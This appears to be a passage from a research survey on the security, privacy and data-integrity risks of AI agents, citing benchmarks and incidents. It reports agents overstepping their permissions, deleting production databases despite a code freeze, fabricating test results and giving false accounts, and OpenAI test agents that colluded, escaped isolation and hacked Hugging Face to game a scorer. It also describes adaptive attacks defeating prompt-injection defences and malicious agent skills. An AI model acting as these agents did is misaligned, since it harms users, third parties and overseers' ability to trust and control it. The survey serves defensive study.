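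Those results describe models that are now obsolete. A fixed set of attacks is also a limited test of newer models, because real attackers can study a defence and change their wording until something works. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, tested 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the papers that introduced them had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

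Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. If a filter stops 95% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 14 times has about an even chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that resists one version of an attack is likely to resist similar ones. In November 2025, Anthropic published results from testing Claude Opus 4.5 against a collection of strong attacks from the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded about a third of the time.

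The tests used different attacks, tools and definitions of success, so the fall from 25% to 5% doesn't measure progress. Newer models have also replaced Opus 4.5 and may resist attacks better. But a model's benchmark score covers only the second link in the chain. Two companies could use the same model and face very different risks if one connects it to a public website and the other to every employee's mailbox.

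### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can also expose private data while doing what its user asked, even if it reads no malicious text. Every call to an outside tool gives that tool's operator whatever the agent includes in the request. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a specialist for the condition described in a medical letter. The agent might paste the patient's name and diagnosis into a search engine, when the diagnosis alone would have been enough. It had permission to read the letter and to search, so checking either action on its own would reveal no problem.

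The research assistant in Meta's example has no access to private accounts, but it still has the user's request, which may contain personal details. Meta therefore recommends telling users how the agent might share their data, in addition to limiting what the agent can access.

Disclosures that are harmless on their own can also combine to reveal too much. The Korea Daily's *Agent AI Security* (2026) describes an example from a Google Research report by Helen Nissenbaum, Dawn Song and others. An assistant tells a restaurant about its user's dietary restrictions and a pharmacy about the user's medication schedule. Each business needs what it receives, but someone who sees both messages could work out the user's medical condition.

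The report also warns about "ghost" information, which stays in an assistant's long-term memory after the user deletes the original. For example, if an assistant saves a summary of an email and the user later deletes the email from the connected account, any salary or family details in the summary remain, and the assistant could pass them on.

These examples are hypothetical, but they show why access rules alone cannot define a privacy loss. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a better test. In this theory, a flow of information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting where someone first shared it. A patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. Whether sending a file is harmful can therefore depend on who receives it.

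That test is hard to apply to agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent may turn one instruction into actions across several services, where different expectations about privacy apply. A request to "organise my trip" might involve an employer's calendar, an airline and a group chat with friends. People haven't yet agreed on what an agent may reasonably share in some of these settings, so developers have no accepted rule to build in. The paper reports disagreement over whether contextual integrity needs revision or replacement.

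The restaurant example also shows why defences against prompt injection do not solve this problem. Those defences can keep out untrusted content or make the model less likely to obey it, but an accidental leak needs only private data, an outward channel and a poor decision about what to send. Limiting the data or the channel still helps. So does asking the user before the agent sends anything sensitive, as the Google researchers recommend.

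### The unapproved post at Meta

A 2026 incident at Meta had real consequences without involving an attacker, though the agent did not send out the data itself. The Information, which saw internal communications and an incident report, found that a software engineer had used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question on an internal forum. The agent then posted its advice there without the engineer's approval.

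The advice was wrong, and another employee acted on it. Futurism's *Panic Stations* recounts that for almost two hours, engineers had access to large amounts of company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta classified the incident as SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale.

A Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled". The company had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access or made data public, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Exposing the data to unauthorised staff was itself a loss of privacy, though the reports document no harm to the people described in the data.

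The case is weaker evidence that action tools are dangerous than headlines about a "rogue" agent suggest. Meta emphasised that the agent made no technical changes. The agent's only known unauthorised action was to publish text, and a person made the change that exposed the data. A chatbot could have given the same bad advice, and the engineer could have copied it into the forum by hand.

The agent's ability to post removed one chance to catch the mistake. With a chatbot, the engineer would have had to read the answer, or at least decide to share it, before anyone else could follow it. The employee who followed the advice did so even though the agent's post was labeled as AI-generated.

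## How does running code lead to security incidents?

In the Meta incident, a person had to act on the agent's bad advice before any data was exposed. An agent that can run code can expose data without a person acting on its advice. *From Thinker to Society*, a survey of agent security (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), describes this change as a step from "thinking wrong" to "acting wrong".

Code execution also differs from most other tools because nobody can list in advance what it will do. An email tool takes a recipient, a subject and some text, each of which a developer can restrict, whereas a code execution tool accepts any program the model can write. Khoo and colleagues define the capability as writing, running and debugging code to automate tasks or solve computational problems, which puts no limit on the kind of task. The permission that lets an agent run a project's tests also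 lets it search the disk for passwords, contact another server or install new software. A developer usually has to restrict the environment in which the code runs to prevent any of these actions.

### Authority that comes with the machine

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) classifies the risks of agents in privileged execution environments, which are machines or containers that hold credentials and can reach important systems. It models an agent as a language model, its tools, the environment in which they run, and the authority available there. Risk arises when that authority exceeds what the task needs and a tool call uses that authority.

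Two of Goel's six categories, capability–intent mismatch and ambient authority, explain most of the risks specific to running code. A capability–intent mismatch is much the same as what OWASP calls excessive functionality. For example, an agent that should only review a few files may have a shell that can change others. Ambient authority is the power a program has because of where it runs. A cloud server often stores access keys in its settings and can reach internal services that are closed to the public. Any program the agent runs there can use those keys and services, even if nobody decided to give the agent that access.

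The two problems need different remedies. Removing an unnecessary shell fixes a mismatch, but a coding agent may need its shell without needing the company's production keys on the same machine.

An agent can also gain authority through other systems. Many companies have automated pipelines that test and release software whenever the code changes. An agent confined to a container may be able to start such a pipeline, which runs with production credentials and permission to deploy. Goel calls this privilege amplification. People can similarly gain access through an agent when a company gives it broad permissions and lets every employee use it. An employee who can't open a confidential repository can ask the agent to fetch its contents, and so can an intruder who has taken over that employee's account.

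Goel tested four scenarios on an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, running each one ten times without safeguards and ten times with them. In one scenario, the agent needed only its tools for reading and writing files, but it used its shell in four of the ten runs. Goel counts those runs as unsafe, although no secrets leaked. In another, the agent ran untrusted commands on a machine with secrets in its settings, and the secrets appeared in its output, logs or network requests in all ten runs. After Goel removed the secrets from the environment, none leaked, and the agent still completed the task in all ten runs. Filtering out injected instructions was less effective, reducing unsafe runs from nine to five.

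Ten runs of an artificial scenario with a model that OpenAI has since replaced are weak evidence of how often this happens at work, and Goel doesn't claim otherwise. The result about secrets should hold up better than the others, because a model can't leak a key that isn't there.

### Faulty and insecure code

An agent can write a program that does its job but also lets an intruder in. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document importer that handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a specially made one write files outside the intended folder. The user tries the importer, sees it work and moves on. If the software goes into use before anyone has checked its security, whoever runs it may later have a security incident.

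To measure how often agents write such code, Wu and colleagues built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. They removed the code that had contained the flaw, which ranged from a single function to much of the project, and told the agent what the replacement should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether the relevant attack succeeded against it. Six agents with recent models wrote working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks. The best agent, built on Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. Each agent therefore wrote working but insecure code for at least 48.5% of the tasks.

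That doesn't mean three quarters of all agent-written code is open to attack, because each task comes from a place where programmers had already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases when they drew on public vulnerabilities. They also gave the agents one attempt and no reminder about security. This fairly represents a user who describes a feature and never reads the code, but not a company with a security team.

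An earlier benchmark, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), found exploitable flaws in more than 70% of the agent-written code that worked. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the share was at least about two thirds for every agent. The tasks were different, so the two figures can't show a trend, but the problem persists with newer models. Longer runs didn't help either. The agents in the newer test almost never dealt with weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy, such as a rule about which users may open which records.

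Agents may write insecure code partly because of the existing code around them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) gave agents identical tasks in projects that differed only in whether the existing code was secure. It used 96 tasks in which the agent built the server side of an application, and 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. Agents working beside insecure code tended to reproduce its flaws, and changes to the prompt could reduce this but not prevent it. When asked to review or explain their own work, the agents often recognised the flaws and attributed them to patterns in the existing code. The models could evidently spot many of these mistakes but didn't avoid them while writing, so a separate security review might catch some of them, even if the same model does it.

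A chatbot can also write insecure code, so this harm is less closely tied to the ability to run code, although a person still has to install the chatbot's program and put it online. Wu and colleagues cite reports of agent-written software that stored secret keys unprotected or had broken login checks, and attackers had already exploited some of this software.

### Hostile code from outside

Agents also run code that strangers wrote. They install packages to get a program working, and some can add new abilities from public registries. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026, has a public registry called ClawHub. Each entry, called a skill, is mainly a set of written instructions for doing something with the agent's tools, sometimes with code attached.

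Koi, a company that sells protection against malicious skills, published the first full count of them in *ClawHavoc* (2026). Koi examined all 2,857 skills then in the registry and judged 341 of them malicious, or about 12%, attributing 335 of these to one campaign. By 16 February, the number of malicious skills had risen to 824, but their share had fallen below 8% as the registry grew to more than 10,700 skills.

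Other figures are higher. Bitdefender, another security company, put the share at about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks, according to Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, gives 36.8%. The result depends on what counts as malicious and, because the registry was growing so fast, on the date of the count. Koi's original count is the easiest to check because the company published the name of every skill it counted.

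Most of the malicious skills posed as useful add-ons, such as tools for tracking cryptocurrency or summarising videos, and told the user to install another program first. That program stole passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and private files. A few skills worked differently, including two that gave the attacker direct control of the computer. Koi counted malicious skills, not victims, so its figures don't show how many people the skills harmed.

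Koi's researchers had seen the same pattern in browser extensions and registries of ordinary software packages, so this danger is not unique to agents. Agents can make the consequences worse, however. *SoK* points out that code in an OpenClaw skill runs with all of the agent's permissions on the computer. Unit 42 notes that a malicious skill can act through accounts where the agent is already logged in. For the harm to occur, somebody must install an unvetted skill and the agent must have access to something worth stealing, such as a user's email, calendar or bank account.

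Checking skills in advance has proved difficult. OpenClaw responded to the early attacks by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, examine published skills. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) studied the registry in June, when it had 65,175 skills. Nearly 78% had neither a star nor a comment from any user, and 85% of the readable ones contained signs of privileged actions, such as running commands or handling credentials. The 85% figure comes from matching patterns in the text, and an ordinary web address can count as network access, so it measures how many skills appear to involve privileged actions, not how many are dangerous.

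Xiong and Zhang's test of the scanners is more worrying. The registry displayed results from three scanners, which disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three covered. They then had two reviewers judge 180 skills by hand. The best scanner caught an estimated 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a closer look, and the worst caught 22%. Those 180 came from a pool of only 276 skills for which the researchers had an exact copy of the current version, so the percentages may not hold for the whole registry. Still, users have little reason to rely on a clean result from one scanner.

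### Access nobody meant the agent to use

An agent can overstep even without a flaw in its code or an attacker, when its permissions extend beyond the task and it has to guess where the task ends. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on harmless requests, such as tidying a folder or deploying a program. It counted a run as overeager if the agent changed something outside the task or read sensitive material it had no reason to open, such as stored login keys. In one example, three of four agents asked to clean up a folder also deleted the only copy of a project's production credentials.

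Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, how often an agent overstepped depended heavily on the product running the model. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which Qu and colleagues ran without a check on each action, overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another.

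Every scenario contains something that could tempt the agent to overstep, so agents probably overstep less often in everyday work. The benchmark also favours products that often stop, because it scores only whether the agent oversteps, not whether it finishes the task. But the differences between products running the same model are good evidence that much of the risk comes from the harness.

Clear instructions also helped. In a set of paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to touch. Without that passage, it overstepped in 17.1% of them. Qu and colleagues treat this mainly as a warning to test designers, because a test can't measure whether an agent infers a boundary if the prompt states it. Stating the boundary is also an easy precaution for users, although few would think to list everything an agent should leave alone.

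### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known case of agents using access that nobody meant to give them happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. The company didn't know at first which model was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own and had been taking a test of their hacking ability, in which Hugging Face had no part.

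In the ExploitGym test, a model tries to exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in a research environment where agents could run commands and programs on a computer and install software packages, but had no direct internet access. To find out the most the models could do, OpenAI used versions that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks and switched off the filters that block such activity in its public products. The agents still reached the internet and found login credentials there. They used these credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to break into those systems.

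Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials belonging to its services. It found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, or with the software it distributes. OpenAI's later technical report added that the agents had run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and entered four accounts on four other services. In two of those accounts, they only read data. OpenAI says that none of this affected its customers' data.

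METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best account of why the agents did it. METR evaluates AI models independently of their developers, and OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

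METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI had said in July that they were after the test's solutions. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had an impossible task, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit couldn't be exploited. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answer to any task without solving it, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place, so the answers the agents already had would have passed. The agents' written reasoning shows that they joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task.

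These findings have limits. METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at the week from 7 to 13 July. It relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and says that these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. A great deal of direct evidence supports the broad finding of a large, coordinated effort to cheat, but the specific figures are estimates.

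Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected its data, and found evidence only three days later that its own agents were responsible.

It is less clear how much the case applies to ordinary coding agents. OpenAI had asked these models to hack, had reduced their refusals, and had given some of them far more computing time than its customers can buy. The model that did most of the work was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. An agent fixing a bug on an office computer works under none of these conditions, and the case doesn't show how often such an agent would attack a third party. But the agents in this case gained administrator access to another company's machines, which was not among the tools OpenAI had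 given them. This is strong evidence that a capable model with a shell and a reason to persist can turn narrow permissions into wide access.

### What isolation can remove

An agent that can't run code can't test the programs it writes. It also can't easily analyse a large dataset or reproduce a fault that a customer has reported. Removing the capability would take away much of what people use coding agents for, so the practical choice is usually where to run the code.

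Agents in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues had no network access, yet they could build, run and test the projects, and they completed most of the tasks. The researchers had installed the necessary software beforehand, which isn't always possible in a real project. But for many tasks, an agent seems to need only a container with a copy of the code, without credentials or an internet connection.

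In such a container, a hostile package has little to steal and no obvious way to send it out, and an overeager agent can damage only the copy. A sandbox can fail, as the Hugging Face case shows, but most agents don't spend days trying to escape. Isolation doesn't make insecure code safe, however, because the code leaves the container when the company releases the program, so it needs a security review first.

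Isolating an agent is also harder when its job is to change something outside its sandbox. Goel warns that a sandbox can block legitimate work, and an agent that deploys software has to reach a server. He recommends replacing broad, long-lived credentials with ones that cover only what the user could do directly. If the user can deploy only to a test server, a mistaken or manipulated agent with that user's credentials can't release its code to customers, unless the test server can start a pipeline that releases it.

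## How does access to files and databases lead to lost or corrupted data?

Many agents work directly on original data, without the protection of a copy. A coding agent usually edits files on its user's disk, and an agent that maintains a website may write to the same database that customers are using. A mistaken change damages the original data as soon as the tool call finishes, even if no attacker is involved.

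### Four kinds of integrity failure

In a deletion, a file or record disappears. In an overwrite, the file keeps its name but the agent replaces its contents, perhaps with placeholder code or nothing. Fabricated content is material that the agent invents and presents as real, such as the results of tests it never ran. Silent corruption is damage that nobody notices at the time, such as a wrong amount in a ledger that otherwise looks fine. A single mistake can belong to more than one category, as when an agent overwrites real sales figures with fabricated ones.

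People usually notice a deleted or overwritten file fairly soon, because a program stops working or a page comes up empty, and they can then restore yesterday's backup. Fabricated content and silent corruption can do a lot of damage before anyone notices, because everything seems to keep working. Suppose an agent changes a few prices in a spreadsheet in March and the owner finds out in June. By then, invoices have gone out with the wrong prices, and colleagues have copied those prices into other documents. Every backup since March contains the errors, and restoring February's would discard three months of legitimate work, so somebody has to find the wrong figures one by one.

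Invented test results cause harm when people base decisions on them. If an agent falsely reports that a program passed all its tests, for example, a company may release the program and not discover its faults until customers report them.

### A study of 290 public reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. GitHub issues, where users report software faults, supplied 205 of them. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the American government's database of software vulnerabilities. The collection excludes duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. It includes 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect.

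Among the 207 incidents and exploits, 44% involved writes, 39% involved deletions and 17% involved leaks of secrets such as passwords and access keys. The writes and deletions, about four fifths of the cases, were integrity failures, and the leaks were privacy losses. In 42% of cases, the harm extended beyond the agent's project to system files, personal documents or stored credentials. One agent corrupted a settings file while installing an MCP server and then deleted the file, so the user lost the configuration and access tokens for every server they had set up.

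Where the agent's reaction was clear from the report, the agent carried on unaware of the harm in 68% of cases, acknowledged it and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for example by claiming to have fixed bugs that were still there. Where the outcome was clear, the loss was unrecoverable in 40% of cases, easy to reverse in 31%, and reversible with considerable effort by the user in 29%. More than half of the unrecoverable losses were total, such as the loss of personal files with no backup, and the others were partial.

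Zhong and colleagues then looked for causes in all 290 reports, many of which had more than one. The model was a cause in 168. In 76 reports it pursued the wrong goal, for instance by deleting files the user had asked it to archive. In 50 it interpreted the task correctly but did too much. One agent was told to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. Some failures were mistakes in using a tool. One agent tried to delete a single oddly named file and deleted the user's entire home folder, because the computer interpreted the file's name as shorthand for that folder.

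Explicit instructions often failed to prevent this. In 38 reports the model ignored an instruction, and in 28 the harness had dropped the instruction from the prompt when it shortened a long conversation. A better model may follow instructions more reliably, but that wouldn't help when the instruction is missing from the prompt.

The harness was a cause in 218 reports. Many harnesses block commands that look dangerous, but these filters check a command's text, not its effect. Loose fixed rules let agents overwrite credentials and discard unsaved work, while strict ones blocked legitimate tasks until users switched them off. One user turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. How users handled approval requests was a factor in 105 reports, and in 80 of those the user had allowed the agent to act without asking.

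These counts don't show that harnesses are more to blame than models. The harness's share is probably raised by the fact that the 290 reports include the 83 weaknesses, and a user can report a faulty safeguard before any model has made a mistake. The two causes also interact, since a safeguard matters most when the model has chosen the wrong action.

The percentages come from public complaints, which are not a random sample of what agents do. Someone who loses a dissertation is much more likely to post about it than someone who restores a file in ten seconds, so the 40% figure is probably too high for mistakes in general. The study also didn't count sessions in which nothing went wrong, so it can't show how often agents damage files. Zhong and colleagues analysed 100 reports by hand to define the categories, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output and refined the definitions.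 Labelling mistakes probably don't explain a large difference, such as the one between agents that carried on and agents that apologised, but they might explain a difference of a few points.

Another bias in the sample is that it probably undercounts silent corruption, because people can only report harm they have noticed. In 83% of the cases where the timing was clear, users noticed the harm immediately.

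### Damage that goes unnoticed

Agents seem to fabricate mostly when a task has already gone wrong. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found fabricated success in 26% of failed runs. The agent claimed to have finished, or to have results, and supplied fake evidence, starting when the run could no longer recover from an earlier error. A user who sees only the final message might therefore find it as confident as one from a successful run.

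A false report can also mislead other agents. When a project is too long for one session, the next agent starts with a fresh prompt and relies on the record the last one left. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined false or unsupported claims in real conversations between developers and their agents, and found that 69.3% of these claims overstated the agent's success. If an agent wrongly records that it has moved all the customer data to a new database, the next agent may delete the old database.

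Agents sometimes damage data without giving any account of it. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested small language models, running on a laptop, on database tasks in which a mistake could destroy records. The agent did some damage in 739 of the main trials. At least 149 of those trials ended without a usable account of the damage, mostly because the agent reached its step limit before it could report. In at least 26 of the 616 reports that agents did write, the agent missed or denied the damage. The study did not test much larger commercial models, which may report more reliably.

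One of the tasks shows how an agent can corrupt data while fixing a problem. A nightly revenue report kept failing because five orders in the database had negative totals, and the user asked the agent to make it work again. In 19 of 612 trials, the agent deleted orders but left untouched the specially marked records that the study used to detect losses. A user who saw the report running again would have had little reason to check for missing orders.

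*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) contains the best measurements of silent corruption. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation, and asked for pairs of edits, the second of which should undo the first. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back into one file in date order. If it made no mistakes, the result would match the original. A program written for each type of document compared the two, ignoring harmless differences such as 200 g becoming 0.2 kg.

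After ten such pairs, or 20 edits, the three best models had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average, compared with about 50% across all 19 models. Around 80% of the damage came from occasional failures that each added at least ten percentage points of damage in a single pair of edits, while many other edits went almost perfectly. A user who checks only the first few edits could easily miss a later one that badly damages the document.

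Weaker models mostly dropped content, while the strongest ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. These errors are harder to spot than missing content, since a ledger with altered amounts still looks complete.

Four OpenAI models did on average six percentage points more damage when they could read and write files and run code in a basic harness than when they had no tools. The main experiment used no tools, so silent corruption isn't specific to agents, although an agent may overwrite the previous version each time it saves.

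Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* later clarified that the benchmark is a stress test, and that commercial systems can reduce the damage by verifying the work. Newer models have also replaced those tested. OpenAI's score rose from 14.7% to 71.5% between models released 16 months apart, so current models probably preserve more. Python code was already an exception, with strong models degrading it by less than 1% on average. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how much an office would lose today, but such rare, large and plausible-looking errors are a good reason not to judge an agent by its first few edits.

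### Replit's deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025, the technology investor Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a company whose platform lets people build and run software by describing what they want. He had spent nine days using it to build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. By the eighth day, Tom's Hardware recounts, Lemkin was already complaining of overwritten code and made-up data. Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) describes his report that the agent had also generated about 4,000 fictional users.

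Lemkin then told the agent to freeze the code, meaning to change nothing. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). When Lemkin questioned it, the agent responded that it had panicked on seeing empty query results. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

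Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, the one the finished application uses, and that this should never be possible. The agent needed a database to build and test the application, but it didn't need permission to delete the live one. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and Masad responded by promising a planning mode in which the agent could not change the code.

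The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion, but he recovered the data. SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup and attributed the agent's claim to hallucination. According to NDTV, Masad said the restore took a single click. The false statement could have done more lasting harm than the deletion if Lemkin had given up on his data. The Stack's suggestion that he should have read the manual is fair, but people who build software by talking to an agent are likely to ask the agent first.

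*The Agent Incident Registry* classifies the Replit case as realised harm, although the data loss was temporary. Replit began separating development databases from production databases immediately afterwards, and its documentation now describes a history for each that can be used to recover data.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in about nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

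The agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging (test) environment when it came across credentials that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. To do this it needed an access token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could also delete volumes.

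Accounts differ on how the agent got this token. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the customer's AI had been "granted" a token with full permissions. But in Railway's own explanation, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees with Crane that the agent found the token on the user's machine. The agent's power to delete production data was ambient authority in Goel's sense, because it came from a token stored on the machine where the agent ran.

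Crane and Railway also disagree about whether Crane could have avoided this. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that this one had account-wide access, the broadest of four levels, and that narrower ones were available, though he concedes that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. A token restricted to the staging environment might have saved the database. However, the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes mostly limit access by project, and he doesn't mention one that could manage domains but not delete volumes.

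The agent's error was to assume, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. In the explanation Crane obtained afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed this. As with Replit, such an explanation can't establish what happened in the model, though it fits the sequence of events. A volume deleted through Railway's website stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but a deletion requested directly by a program took effect at once, with no recovery period.

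Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, so the backups were lost too. Crane's most recent other backup was three months old. The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway also held separate disaster backups at another site. Crane had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later he still didn't know whether the data could be recovered. Cooper's team restored it from those backups within 30 minutes of getting in touch with Crane, and Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete. Much of the disruption therefore came from the delay in finding and restoring an existing backup. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs and to the backups.

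Agents have also used stray credentials in experiments. In their database trials, Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's login in a table. Agents with limited permissions found the login in 106 trials and used it in 24 of them, usually after the database had refused a command. In most of those 24 trials, the agent used the login to make a change that the user had asked for. Kaya and colleagues made this count after seeing their first results. A single model accounted for 20 of the 24 uses, so the rate may be very different for other models.

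### What makes a loss recoverable

Both companies recovered their data from copies that the agent had not destroyed. Kaya and colleagues describe a third such case. In February 2026, a coding agent working on a migration for DataTalks.Club deleted the production database and its automatic snapshots. The data was restored a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally. Backups give little protection against an agent whose credentials can delete them.

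In one of their experiments, a script applied 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table, to four common database systems, without any AI model involved. With no backups, nearly every deletion or unwanted change that the database had accepted was permanent. With the minimum backup that each system's makers recommend, the researchers recovered all the protected records. However, they had made the backups just before the mistakes, so no legitimate work was lost. A company that restores last night's backup would still lose today's orders unless it also keeps a log of changes.

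A database's default settings made a large difference to whether data destroyed by agents could be recovered. With broad permissions, agents destroyed protected records in about 14% of trials on a system called Cassandra and about 15% on MySQL. All of the MySQL losses were permanent, but none of the Cassandra losses were, because Cassandra automatically saves a snapshot before anyone empties or deletes a table. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MySQL, because it normally keeps a log that might have helped recover the records, and the researchers had cleared that log before each trial.

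In more than half of the trials with permanent losses, the agent destroyed only a backup table stored beside the original. Most of these trials came from a task with instructions to remove everything except the tables on a list, and the list left out the backup. In others, the user had asked for more disk space and the backup looked like the easiest thing to remove. The company would not have noticed the loss until it needed the backup.

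Programmers often rely on Git, which records successive versions of a project. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git tracks only selected files inside the project and stores its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. They propose a filesystem called YoloFS, which holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

These protections work only if someone notices the damage in time. ClickHouse, another database in the experiments, keeps a deleted table for eight minutes by default, and Railway now keeps a deleted volume for two days. Two days is probably long enough for someone to notice a missing customer database, but a few altered prices in a spreadsheet could easily go unnoticed for longer.

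## What do planning, memory and delegation add?

A plan affects things outside the model only when the agent acts on it. For example, an agent that decides to delete a customer database needs a tool that can reach the database. If it has one, planning determines whether the agent uses the tool, what it does first and how long it keeps trying when something fails. Memory lets the agent use material from earlier sessions in these plans, and delegation lets it give parts of them to other agents.

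### Is planning a cause or an amplifier?

An agent's plan is often one cause of a single incident. At PocketOS, a better plan would have saved the database that day, but the stray token would still have been there the next time an agent made a mistake. No plan could have deleted the database without that token.

Planning is best seen as an amplifier of risk, which can make harm from an agent's other capabilities more likely and more extensive. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Just Do It!?*, a study by UC Riverside, Microsoft and Nvidia. They told agents that operate a computer through its screen to set aside 20,000 GB of disk space as extra memory, far more than the disk could hold. After failing in the graphical settings, agents tried powerful system commands, which sometimes damaged the disk's layout so badly that the virtual machine could no longer start. The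 damage depended on both the agents' persistence and their access to those commands.

### Permitted steps that combine into harm

The term "amplifier" fits less well when several steps combine to cause a harm that no single tool could have caused. Goel describes an agent that reads a file, processes the contents and writes the result. Each step is permitted, but together they let whoever controls the input file decide what the agent writes.

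Suppose a shop has an agent that reads suppliers' price lists, converts them to the shop's format and saves them to the online catalogue. A supplier has no direct access to the catalogue, but if its list gives a price as 5 instead of 50, customers see the wrong price even though the agent converted the list correctly. If the agent also takes product numbers from the list, the supplier can decide which entries it overwrites, including a competitor's. None of this requires prompt injection, and checking each step separately would find nothing wrong. A useful check has to track the data from its source to the entries it changes, for example with a rule that a supplier's list may change only that supplier's products.

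Goel tested a related chain, in which scripts in an automated pipeline leaked secrets. All ten runs without safeguards were unsafe. In ten runs with a policy check on the combined steps, none were unsafe and the agent completed every task.

### Working out what the tools can do together

To write such rules, a developer has to know which combinations an agent's tools allow. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that works this out from the tools' code before the agent runs. The model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, but nothing ensures that a description matches the code. For example, a weather tool could return a forecast as described and also send out a file of passwords. Earlier studies cited in the paper found mismatches in 10% to 13% of cases among MCP tools.

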